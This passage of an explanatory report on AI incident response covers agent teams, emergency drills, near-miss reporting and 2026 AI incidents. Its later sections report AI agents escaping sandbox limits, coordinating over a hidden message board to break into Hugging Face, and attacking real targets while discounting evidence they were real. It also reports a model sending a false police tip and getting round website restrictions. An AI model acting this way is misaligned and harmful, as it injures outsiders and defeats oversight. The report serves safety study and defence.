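Another AI model read the transcripts to find out why. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they discovered less often that it was missing patients. When they did, they were less likely to try to fix the problem and more likely to ignore it, excuse it or leave it to another agent. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, after Darley and Latané's work. They then tried several remedies and calculated how much of each improvement came from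 more testing, how much from more discovery and how much from more fixing.

| Arrangement | Cases caught, compared with an ordinary team | Share explained by testing, discovering and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | +13 points, which could be chance | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | +26 points | 76% |
| Team with a written safety specification | +15 points | 6% |
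| Team with both a lead and a specification | +32 points | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. The project manager wrote the specification before dividing up the work, and it seems to have helped in a different way, by making each agent more cautious about its own part. Using both the lead and the specification was the most reliable remedy. The lead alone did less well with two of the five models.

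Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably close it either, and neither did requiring all programmers to pass concerns up to the project manager. A reviewer who sees only one part can be right to approve it even though the complete program misses half the patients.

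The results varied between tasks. When the agents built a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the difference. Developers therefore cannot assume that a model whose teams behave well on one task will behave well on another.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models. The model that analysed the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its findings, although it had to support each finding with a quotation. A high score did not always mean a better answer, since a program that treated every patient would have caught every case, but at four times the permitted cost. The researchers partly allowed for this by testing single agents told to take responsibility for safety.

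A developer can name a lead agent with little more than a few lines of instructions. The lead needs permission to change other agents' work and explicit instructions to test the finished system on real data. It is a copy of the same model as its teammates, so it may miss the same problems they do, and a person should be able to stop the team without the lead's approval.

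## Rehearsing emergencies

The right to stop work is of little use if the means of stopping it fails, as OpenAI's automatic shutdown did in September 2026. An organisation can discover such a fault before an emergency by rehearsing. It can also find out who answers the phone at night, who has the authority to decide, and how long each step takes.

### Tabletop exercises, drills and full-scale exercises

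In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through their response to an invented emergency. In a drill, one team carries out one task. In a full-scale exercise, several organisations send real people and equipment to a simulated disaster. *Use of Simulation in Full-Scale Exercises for Response to Disasters* (Pek, Quah and colleagues, 2023) also includes the functional exercise, from the World Health Organization's list, which tests much of one organisation's response in a realistic simulation.

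| Exercise | What it tests | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Whether the plan makes sense and people know their roles | A few hours of staff time | Whether anyone can do what they say they would do |
| Drill | Skill, equipment and speed in one task | Usually less than a day for one team | Handovers between teams |
| Full-scale | Coordination between organisations under pressure | Long preparation and often hundreds of people | Emergencies unlike the one in the script |

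A drill can reveal that a supplier's phone number is out of date, because an engineer has to dial it. In a tabletop exercise, she only has to say that she would call. Tabletop exercises also compress time, so a group can cover several stages of an emergency in a morning but will not learn where the delays are.

Most organisations need a mixture of exercise types. Hospitals in England must test their communications every six months, hold a tabletop exercise every year and a live exercise every three years, according to Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020) in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*. A realistic rehearsal need not be expensive. Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)*, reviewed exercises in which symbols on a board stand in for patients while staff work against the clock. They found that these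 exercises gave many of the same learning benefits as full-scale ones.

### How to run an exercise

1. Choose an objective that the exercise can settle. "Can the weekend engineer restore last week's version within 30 minutes?" is better than "test our readiness".
2. Write a scenario with timed surprises, each of which forces a decision. Someone outside the team should look for convenient assumptions in it.
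3. Run it without warning where that is safe. People who know the date will check their phones and read the plan the night before.
4. Give an observer the sole job of recording who decided what, and when.
5. Discuss the exercise with the participants the same day, and write the findings within a week.
6. Give each fix an owner, a date and a budget, and repeat the part of the exercise that failed.

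Staff can mistake an unannounced drill for a real emergency. In January 2018 a supervisor at Hawaii's emergency management agency held one at a change of shift. The recorded message included the word "exercise" but also the phrase "this is not a drill". One employee believed the threat was real and sent the whole state a missile warning, which the agency took 38 minutes to correct. An unannounced exercise therefore needs an unmistakable label, a way to call it off, and equipment that cannot reach the public.

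Organisers often neglect the last two steps. Of the 20 studies of full-scale exercises that Pek and colleagues reviewed, 11 did not mention any discussion with participants afterwards. ASPR TRACIE's *Exercise Program Topic Collection* (2026), a US government guide, lists several free templates for findings and improvement plans.

### Breaking real systems on purpose

Software companies can go further than most drills by deliberately breaking part of a working system, because they can repair it within minutes. This is called fault injection. In 2010 Netflix, which runs its video service on computers rented from Amazon, described Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down some of those computers at random. It runs in working hours, when engineers are there to respond. In a larger exercise, Chaos Kong, Netflix moves all its traffic out of one region, as if Amazon's computers there had failed.

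In a 2016 article, Ali Basiri and colleagues at Netflix described how to test a service by deliberately introducing faults. Engineers choose a measure of normal service, such as how many people start a video each second, and predict that a certain fault will not change it. They introduce the fault for a small share of users, compare them with a similar group without the fault, and stop if the measure falls.

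Google has held a disaster test lasting several days every year since 2006. Kripa Krishnan, who ran the programme, wrote in 2012 that it keeps key experts and leaders from taking part, to find out whether everyone else can manage without them. *Site Reliability Engineering*, a book by Google's engineers, describes a test in which they blocked access to one database out of a hundred to see what depended on it. Within minutes, people inside and outside the company could not use important services. The engineers called off the test, but their procedure for undoing the change failed because they had never tried it. They restored access another way within an hour, and Google now tests the undo procedure first.

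The evidence that fault injection prevents outages comes mainly from the companies that use it. In September 2015 a fault at Amazon disrupted many websites in one region, and Netflix credited its practice with Chaos Kong for keeping its own disruption brief. Peter Alvaro and colleagues reported in 2016 that they had found new faults at Netflix by using a program to choose which failures to combine. With 100 services that can each work or fail, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰, so random shutdowns will never try most of them. Nobody appears to have compared outages at similar companies with and without fault injection.

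The method also requires that engineers can reverse any harm it causes. An AI developer can disconnect a server during a test, but it cannot give real patients dangerous advice to see how quickly staff respond. The developer has to introduce that fault in a copy of the service instead.

### Do exercises improve the real response?

Reviewers often sort the evidence by four levels that the training researcher Donald Kirkpatrick proposed: whether people liked the training, what they learned, whether they behaved differently afterwards, and whether results improved. Pek and colleagues selected 20 studies from 5,488 articles. Fifteen measured learning and seven measured participants' reactions. Only one measured behaviour and patients' survival in a real emergency, a school shooting in Colorado six months after an exercise. All 20 studies were observational, and the reviewers' conclusion that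 the exercises seemed "generally effective" rests mostly on what happened during the exercises.

Other reviewers reached similar conclusions. ASPR TRACIE summarises a 2017 review that found exercises increased knowledge and confidence, but could not establish whether they improved real responses. Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, still described research on the effect on real emergencies as underdeveloped. Of the 15 studies they reviewed, only six gave enough information to meet more than half of the quality criteria.

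Participants' confidence after an exercise is a poor measure of how well they would perform in an emergency. In *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic*, an evaluation of tabletop exercises, more than 85% of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that they were better prepared. They may be right, but a pleasant day with an easy scenario could have produced the same answer.

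Childbirth offers better evidence because its emergencies are common enough to count. Sometimes a baby's shoulder gets stuck after the head is born, and staff have minutes to free it. Tim Draycott and colleagues reported in 2008 that after a hospital in Bristol made all its maternity staff practise for this emergency, the share of such babies who were injured fell from 9.3% to 2.3%. But the study only compared one hospital before and after the training. Erik Lenguerrand and colleagues tested a broader course of emergency training by introducing it in random order across 12 Scottish maternity units. They found no clear reduction in the number of babies born in poor condition.

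### Manchester, 2017

In May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people at Manchester Arena. Two months earlier, health services in the city had held two exercises using a draft plan for sharing out casualties among hospitals. The first, Exercise Elsa, was a tabletop exercise for 108 people, mostly commanders. A week later, in Exercise Socrates, staff worked in real time to handle 187 casualties from an imaginary attack on the airport.

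Skryabina and colleagues surveyed 86 people who had responded to terrorist attacks that year, nearly all of them in Manchester. Of those who had attended Socrates, 24 out of 28 said it had made a difference to their response. For Elsa it was 5 out of 13, three of whom had been to both. People who had attended an exercise also felt better prepared by their training than those who had not, but this was the only significant difference in 18 comparisons. They rated their own performance at 4.06, against 3.94 for everyone else, a difference that could easily be chance.

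The respondents were volunteers giving their opinions months later, and several of the researchers worked for Public Health England, which had helped with the exercises, so the paper is wrong to call this "strong objective evidence". The interviews are more persuasive because they describe particular decisions. Managers used the draft plan on the night because Socrates had given them confidence in it, so ambulance controllers did not have to phone each hospital to ask how many patients it could take. One interviewee kept space in the operating theatres for head injuries, as they had learned to do at the exercise.

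The rescue at the arena itself went much worse. John Saunders, who chaired the public inquiry, reported in 2022 that fire crews took more than two hours to arrive and that the emergency services had failed to share information. The police had seen part of the problem a year before the attack, when the officer in charge of the first response had too much to do in a large exercise called Winchester Accord, but they had not fixed it. The hospitals had practised recently and corrected the problems they found, for example in how they supplied blood. The city's experience therefore supports rehearsal, but only where somebody acts on the results.

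### Hurricane Pam

Hurricane Pam was a fictional storm that flooded New Orleans in a planning exercise. In August 2000, Louisiana asked the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) for money to plan for such a storm. According to *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the US Senate's report on Hurricane Katrina, the money was approved only in March 2004. Planners had six weeks, too little time to write a plan and then test it, so they designed an exercise in which the participants would write the plan.

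More than 300 people took part in July 2004. They worked from a forecast that was accurate in many respects. It predicted widespread flooding, hospitals losing power, and hundreds of thousands of people needing to leave after the storm. The planners had dropped pre-storm evacuation from the exercise. Witnesses told the Senate that other plans already covered it, while Senator Susan Collins blamed funding cuts, according to Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006).

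FEMA postponed a follow-up session that September because it could not find $15,000 for travel, at most 1% of what it eventually committed to the project. The workshop on transport took place in late July 2005. Participants judged that plans for moving people were less than 10% complete, and wrote a timeline that called for 600 buses and 1,200 drivers to be in place 50 hours before a storm. No level of government arranged the buses or drivers before Katrina struck on 29 August.

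The unfinished plan still helped. Rescuers took people to the nearest dry ground, as the participants had agreed, and doctors treated many at medical stations first proposed in the exercise. *Hurricane Katrina*, the Senate's full report, credits officials who used the drafts on their own initiative. But other people waited on dry ground for days without food or water because there was no transport to take them further. The exercise had correctly identified the shortage of buses, but nobody hired any as a result.

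### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016 the British government rehearsed its response to an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. The organisers concluded that the country's plans and capacity were insufficient for a severe pandemic. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) describes what was done about this warning.

A committee of ministers discussed pandemics in February 2017 without mentioning the exercise's main conclusion. It asked for a new board to carry out the improvements by early 2018, and never met again. The board did not meet for a year from November 2018, while officials prepared for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. By June 2020, work on 14 of the 22 lessons was still incomplete. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the Inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him.

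Some ministers argued that the work on leaving the European Union had also helped, by adding about 15,000 staff and improving knowledge of medical supplies. The Inquiry accepted these benefits but objected to a system that could prepare for one emergency only by stopping work on another.

The exercise itself had faults too. Only 8 of the 42 local groups that plan for emergencies took part. Nobody practised stopping the virus from spreading, so a government that had implemented all 22 lessons might still have had no system for mass testing. Officials followed up poorly on the lessons they had, and a wider set of scenarios would have given them better ones.

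The Covid Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* asks governments to publish a report within three months of every civil emergency exercise and an action plan within six. The government replied that it would aim for three months but that a report on one of its largest exercises may take up to twelve, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*. Publication would have helped with Exercise Cygnus, because the Local Government Association obtained that report only in 2020, through another body's legal action.

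### Plans that reassure

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke attributed poor preparation to plans that serve mainly to convince the public and regulators that experts are in control. An organisation that wants to do something hazardous has to persuade others that it could cope with the worst case. If nobody has ever dealt with such an event, planners draw on smaller, familiar ones and write as if the large one were similar. Clarke called these plans fantasy documents, though the planners may believe them.

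His examples include American plans for surviving a nuclear war and the oil industry's plan for a large spill in Alaska. The Alaska plan described a spill of 200,000 barrels as highly unlikely. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled more than that, and the barge that should have brought the equipment was out of service. Even a prompt response would probably have recovered only a small part of the oil, as in other large spills.

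The tsunami of March 2011 tested how well two groups of Japanese schoolchildren had been prepared. At Okawa primary school, the emergency manual said to evacuate to a vacant lot or park, without naming one that was safe. Teachers and children waited in the playground for most of an hour, and 74 children died. In the city of Kamaishi, the engineer Toshitaka Katada had spent years training pupils to run uphill at once and not to trust the official flood map. Pupils at one school, which the map showed as safe, ran to their usual refuge, decided it was too low and climbed further. Nearly all of the city's roughly 3,000 schoolchildren survived.

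Clarke's criticism fits Okawa's manual, which met a requirement but helped no one. It does not fit Kamaishi, where people had practised a simple action they were able to take. It only partly fits Cygnus, because the organisers said bluntly that the plans would not work, and the reassurance came from the board that was supposed to fix them. A useful way to tell a working plan from a fantasy is to ask when staff last carried out its hardest step and how long it took.

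### What AI developers and governments have rehearsed

No AI developer appears to have published that kind of record. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) gives some details of the companies' private war games about the aftermath of a catastrophe. Executives think the most likely catastrophe is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. OpenAI confirmed that it holds "preparedness exercises" where teams discuss a range of scenarios, and Anthropic declined to comment. Curi writes that the planning focuses on educating members of Congress. That may shape the laws passed after a disaster, but it will not show whether the person on duty can withdraw a model.

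Governments have published a little more. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held two tabletop exercises with AI companies in 2024 and drew on them for a January 2025 guide to sharing information about attacks on AI systems. In 2025, the research institute RAND published lessons from games in which players acted as senior American officials during a cyberattack by AI agents. Both publications address coordination between organisations more than how quickly any one developer responds.

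*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of high-risk AI should have to show regulators that they keep risks below set limits, and that the evidence should cover their capacity to respond to emergencies. This evidence would be more convincing if it included the times recorded in an unannounced drill and a list of the faults not yet fixed. A developer could publish both without revealing how to attack its systems.

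### An invented example: Friday evening

Suppose a developer releases a new version of its model at 10 a.m. on Wednesday. In an emergency exercise at 6.40 p.m. on Friday, a pharmacist writes to customer support that the model is confusing milligrams with micrograms and recommending dangerous doses for children. The organisers have planted this fault in a copy of the service. Staff know there will be an exercise this quarter, but not when, and every message begins with the word "exercise".

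The organisers have prepared four surprises. At 7.30 the first engineer on call does not answer. At 8.15 the team learns that nobody can reach the only manager who may withdraw a model. At 9.55 a hospital supplier reports that its software no longer works with the old version. At 10.30 a journalist asks how many people have received wrong doses. An observer records these times:

| Event | Time | Minutes since the previous event |
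|---|---|---|
| The pharmacist's message arrives | 6.40 p.m. | |
| Someone reads it and raises the alarm | 7.25 p.m. | 45 |
| An engineer reproduces the fault | 8.10 p.m. | 45 |
| A deputy decides to withdraw the new version | 9.30 p.m. | 80 |
| The company's app returns to the old version | 9.50 p.m. | 20 |
| The last business customer does so | 11.40 p.m. | 110 |

Suppose the real service would have given 30 wrong doses an hour through the app and 10 through business customers. Between the pharmacist's message and the end of the exercise, the number would be

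(30 × 3 hours 10 minutes) + (10 × 5 hours) = 95 + 50 = 145.

If the manager on duty could withdraw a model without asking anyone, and did so within 10 minutes, the whole response would be 70 minutes faster and prevent about 47 of these. The team should make this change, which would take little effort.

But the model had already been giving wrong doses for 56 hours and 40 minutes when the pharmacist wrote. At 40 people an hour, that is about 2,270 people, and even withdrawing the model instantly would not help them. Somebody has to find and warn them, and in this exercise nobody thought of it until the journalist's question at 10.30. The observer should therefore also record when the first warning goes out and what share of those people it reaches. If the company has deleted some of the conversations to protect privacy, it needs a public warning and someone with the authority to issue one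 at night.

The team's list of fixes would include a faster way for customer support to reach the engineers, a deputy who can make each decision when the usual person is away, a warning drafted in advance, and a test of children's doses before the next release. The team should mark each fix as done only after repeating that part of the exercise, for instance by sending customer support another message on another Friday and timing the reply.

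## Handling near misses and investigating incidents

A near miss is a real event that could have caused serious harm but did not, so it can expose weaknesses that nobody thought to include in a rehearsal. Near misses are also common. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1% did major harm. It also cites an estimate that near misses may be up to 300 times as frequent as harmful events. At that ratio, an organisation with one accident every five years would have 60 near misses a year to learn from.

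A crash in December 1974 showed American aviation the danger of not sharing reports of near misses. A TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

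### From noticing to sharing

An organisation has to do seven things with a near miss, and it can fail at any of them.

1. **Notice it.** Someone, or a monitoring program, has to recognise that the event was dangerous. This is hard when nothing bad followed.
2. **Report it.** The form should take a few minutes, and it should go to someone other than the reporter's own manager.
3. **Triage it.** A reader decides how serious it is and how quickly someone must act.
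4. **Escalate it.** A serious report goes to a named person who can stop the work. If that person does not reply within a set time, it goes to the next one.
5. **Investigate it.** Staff save the records first, then find out why the event happened and why no defence stopped it sooner.
6. **Fix the cause.** Each fix has an owner and a date.
7. **Share the result.** The reporter hears what changed, and so does anyone else who runs the same risk.

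Judging a near miss by its result leads to poor triage, because the result was harmless by definition. In 2010 a working group of airline safety staff proposed asking instead what the most credible outcome would have been if the event had turned into an accident, and how effective the remaining defences were. Suppose an engineer finds that a customer database has been open to the public for a week and that nobody has looked at it. The report is urgent because the most credible outcome was serious and only luck prevented it.

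Fixes are often weak even after a proper investigation. In a 2017 paper, Kathryn Kellogg and colleagues reviewed 302 investigations carried out over eight years at an American hospital. The most common remedies were training, changes to a process and reminders of existing policy, and several types of event kept happening despite repeated investigations. A connector that physically fits only the right tube is a stronger fix than a reminder because it doesn't depend on tired people remembering what to do.

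### Aviation's reporting system

After the 1974 crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots were wary of describing their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so the FAA soon handed the work to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. The system has since received more than two million reports, and Wei and Heim call it the gold standard for voluntary reporting.

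Reports are confidential at first and anonymous later. A pilot or controller writes their name and phone number on a strip attached to the form. Analysts with experience of flying or air traffic control read the report and can phone the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the strip as proof of the report, removes identifying details from the rest of the report and adds it to a public database. If a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can correct it. A fully anonymous form would protect the reporter better, but analysts couldn't ask follow-up questions.

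Reporters also get limited immunity. The FAA will not fine them or suspend their licence for a violation if they reported it within ten days, it was inadvertent, and they have not had another in the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation. Immunity does not cover crimes or accidents, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities with the name attached. The immunity binds only the FAA, so an employer can still discipline a pilot who admits a mistake.

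Protection of this kind can greatly increase reporting. Denmark changed its law in 2001 to give air traffic controllers confidentiality and freedom from punishment for most mistakes they reported. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, mostly because controllers reported more of the incidents that occurred.

Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems combine learning with holding companies to account, because the two aims need opposite designs. People report more freely to someone who cannot punish them, but a regulator that imposes penalties needs names. Wei and Heim suggest a separate system for each aim. The person who reads voluntary reports should know the work, have no power over the reporter's career and have no responsibility for the schedule.

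Aviation's reporting system may not work as well in other industries. NASA also runs a confidential system for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 companies had joined by 2022, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be much more willing to join such a system. Developers compete closely, guard technical details that an investigator would need, and have almost no unions, which help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes. A developer can still copy the essentials internally by setting up a confidential channel read by a team outside its research and product groups.

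### Blame and accountability

A system that never punished anyone would protect people who knowingly endanger others. In 2001 David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, proposed basing the response on what a person did rather than on how much harm followed, an approach now usually called a just culture. Suppose three engineers each start a training run with a faulty setting. The first mistyped a number, so her manager should comfort her and redesign the form. The second skipped the review because everyone on his team skips it. He needs coaching, and somebody should find out why the team skips it. The third knew the setting was dangerous and hid it to meet a deadline, which deserves discipline.

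In his 1997 book, James Reason recommended a further check, the substitution test, in which investigators consider whether a colleague with the same training would probably have done the same in the same situation. If so, punishing this person will not prevent the next person from doing it too. Colleagues may disagree about the answer, and the safety researcher Sidney Dekker has argued that the important question is who gets to decide which behaviour is unacceptable. If investigators also decide on punishment, witnesses will be defensive in every interview. American accident investigators work for a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which cannot fine anyone or suspend a licence.

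Under this approach, an air traffic controller who admits a mistake should be safe from punishment, but managers remain accountable for what they do with reports. An executive who receives forty reports about the same runway should have to explain what changed in response.

### Do near misses teach or reassure?

The evidence that learning from near misses prevents accidents is modest. Wei and Heim cite a 1999 paper by Jones, Kirchsteiger and Bjerke for the claim that reducing near misses can also reduce harmful events. This is plausible where the two have the same causes, but a company that cuts its near misses is probably improving in other ways too, which could also reduce harmful events. In 2015 Charitini Stavropoulou and colleagues reviewed 43 studies of incident reporting in hospitals. They found that reports sometimes led to new procedures, but found little evidence that patients did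 better as a result.

The most useful study covers American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley reported in 2016 that airlines improved their safety after accidents, both their own and those of other companies. Airlines also improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those without a clear sign of danger. The study was observational, but it compared each airline with itself over time, so lasting differences between airlines cannot explain the result.

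Experiments suggest why airlines missed the less obvious warnings and how the normalisation of deviance can begin. In a 2008 paper, Dillon and Tinsley asked students and people from the space industry to judge an imaginary manager who had skipped a check on a spacecraft because of time pressure. Some read that the mission succeeded, some that it failed, and some that a lucky alignment with the sun saved it after a fault appeared. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the one whose mission had gone smoothly. In another experiment, people who knew about earlier near misses were more willing to drive a Mars rover into a dangerous storm, although the odds of damage had not changed.

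The wording of a report can counter the effect. Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found in 2012 that people became less cautious about hurricanes when an earlier escape looked like proof of safety, and more cautious when the description stressed how close the damage had come. A report that says "only the backup worked" is more likely to get someone to repair the main system than a report of the same event that says "the backup worked".

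### Washington, January 2025

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter was on a charted route along the Potomac River that passed under the approach to one of the runways. At the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet, a helicopter over the east bank would have been about 75 feet below a landing plane.

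The NTSB's chairwoman, Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, gave Congress the investigators' analysis, which shows how much evidence of the danger already existed:

- Pilots had filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and planes near the airport from February 2020 to October 2024, in one of several reporting systems.
- Radar data from 2018 to early 2025 contained 348 occasions when a plane came within 500 feet of a helicopter on this route or a neighbouring one.
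- An automated system produced 874 reports of possible risks in the area between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near mid-air collision.

People had noticed and reported near misses reasonably well, but reviewers had failed to pick out the most dangerous ones. They mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. Pilots who said they could see another aircraft were allowed to keep clear of it by eye, so a helicopter could pass dangerously close without breaking any rule. Reviewers also had no fixed definition of "too close", and one official admitted that their judgements could differ. The NTSB has since asked for an objective definition and a public database of such encounters.

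The strongest warning came from controllers at the airport and did not depend on the data. After a helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a group of controllers proposed moving or abolishing that stretch of the route. The group made further proposals in later years, and members remembered getting no explanation of why the FAA did not adopt them. The FAA also refused to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart, saying that such markings were for hazards on the ground. The controllers had identified the danger more than a decade before the accident, and this is the best evidence that the NTSB was not relying on hindsight.

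Information about close calls was also poorly shared. Helicopters often set off collision alarms in passenger planes, but the helicopter operators were mostly unaware of it. One operator changed its procedures when it learned that its helicopters had been setting off these alarms. The NTSB wants the FAA to tell everyone involved in a close call about it while the records are still fresh.

Fear explains only part of this. Some FAA staff feared retaliation, and one safety specialist would talk to investigators only after retiring. But the airport's controllers said they were comfortable using their confidential reporting system, and they filed about 40 reports a year. Army pilots also felt free to raise concerns, yet those in the brigade involved filed no hazard reports in the year before the accident. The safety manager for its five battalions could spend only half his time on flight safety.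 A culture without blame does little good if reporting is not routine and nobody has time to read the reports.

The FAA removed the dangerous stretch of the route six weeks after the collision. NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failure to act on earlier recommendations among the causes. KTVZ quotes Homendy as saying that "for years, no one listened". Getting fixes made has remained difficult. Shepardson's *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’* (2026) reports that the NTSB rejected the FAA's responses to 11 of 33 recommendations that September. A month earlier, Skores's *A passenger jet that came too close to Trump’s Marine One helicopter* (2026) reported that aircraft were still getting too close together.

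### The weeks before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI staff were testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The staff had seen warnings for more than a month before the break-in. This timeline comes mostly from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date | What staff knew | What happened next | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent exchanging messages with others through an internal service, and saw agents reach the internet without permission | The activity continued | Escalation |
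| 27 June | A security alert went off, and responders traced it to a test of the agents' hacking skills | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop | Triage |
| 5 July | A second alert followed the failure of the internal service, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI shut the service down and revoked the agents' access | None, but it came eight days after the first alert |
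| 7 July | The leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the agents' message board or understand its importance | The tests resumed | Investigation |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI did not know that its agents were inside Hugging Face | The break-in continued | Noticing |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual activity inside OpenAI | The next day, staff made the connection and told Hugging Face | None |

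OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. But hindsight can distort this kind of judgement. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff told some people how a historical event had turned out and asked how likely that outcome had been beforehand. They rated it more likely than people who hadn't been told, and were largely unaware that knowing the outcome had influenced them. Outsiders also don't know how many similar alerts OpenAI's staff received that summer and correctly dismissed.

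The decision of 27 June is the easiest to defend. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, so responders had some reason to expect activity that looked like hacking. But this activity was on the company's own network, and answering the two triage questions would have favoured a stop. The most credible bad outcome was an attack on someone outside the company. The main remaining defence was the barrier between the agents and the internet, and another team had already seen agents get past it in May. If the responders did not know this, they made their decision without important evidence.

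Hindsight is a weaker excuse for what happened in late May. Agents were using the internet when OpenAI had forbidden it, and people could see that without foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face. It would have been enough to have a rule that any such access stops the run until someone has explained it.

The restart on 7 July is the hardest to excuse, because by then OpenAI had confirmed that agents had seized control of an internal system. Staff responded by blocking the weaknesses they had found, restricting what agents could do, and informing the software's supplier. But the people who responded on 27 June had known that agents were using a message board, and that information had not reached the leaders in a form that made its importance clear. The repairs therefore dealt with the route the agents had used but did not address why so many of them were cooperating to get out, and agents were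 on the internet again the day after the restart.

OpenAI was also slow to connect the break-in with its own tests. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to find out whether its own data was safe. Few companies would have suspected themselves, but after this case, an AI developer that hears of an attack by AI agents should check its own test records the same day.

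An investigator can reduce hindsight bias by taking all the alerts from the same two months, removing dates and outcomes, and asking engineers from elsewhere which ones should have led the team to stop the run. If they single out the 27 June alert, the decision to continue was poor, but if they also choose thirty others, the alerts need improving. The exercise works best before the incident becomes public.

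### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour. They received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning and published a 91-page analysis. But Forlini reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which excludes the observation in May, the June alert, the shutdown and the discovery on 19 July. The public therefore relies on OpenAI's account of most of the human decisions. The company says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

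The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation could take months, while a smaller one could establish basic facts sooner. For a full investigation, METR wants investigators to be able to interview staff, read complete records, search the training data and run the models themselves. It also wants developers to log incidents systematically. METR had already documented 44 cases from several companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

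Anthropic gave METR wider access to investigate the break-ins by Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic says the agreement covers records from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks at first, and both sides can agree to extend it.

Anthropic's case also shows the value of sharing information about incidents, and why a first report should state what happened but leave the causes open. Virtualization Review (2026) reports that the company stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, and identified three incidents the next day. The earliest dated from April. In its first report, Anthropic said that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that explanation after finding that the models had tended to dismiss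 strong evidence that the targets were real.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police learned of the false tip only when Anthropic told them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic did so on 7 October, 81 days after the tip. The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives.

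Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and other cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms or got round restrictions on real websites. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies, and Anthropic notified each agency. It judged that the cases had minimal real-world effect and were much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

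That describes the result fairly but understates the risk. If the police's spam filter, the only defence known to have worked, had let the tip through, detectives could have wasted time on it or questioned an innocent person. More than two months is also a long time for a developer to leave someone unaware that its software has lied to them. Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, but that won't shorten the delay if it happens again. To do that, Anthropic needs monitoring that detects when a model submits a form on somebody else's website.

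Anthropic published the report voluntarily and plans to publish others regularly, with stated criteria for what they include. If critics treat each disclosure as proof that the company is unusually careless, its competitors will have a reason to look less hard for their own problems.

### What the law requires

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report incidents. Fines can reach $1 million under California's law and $1 million for a first violation under New York's.

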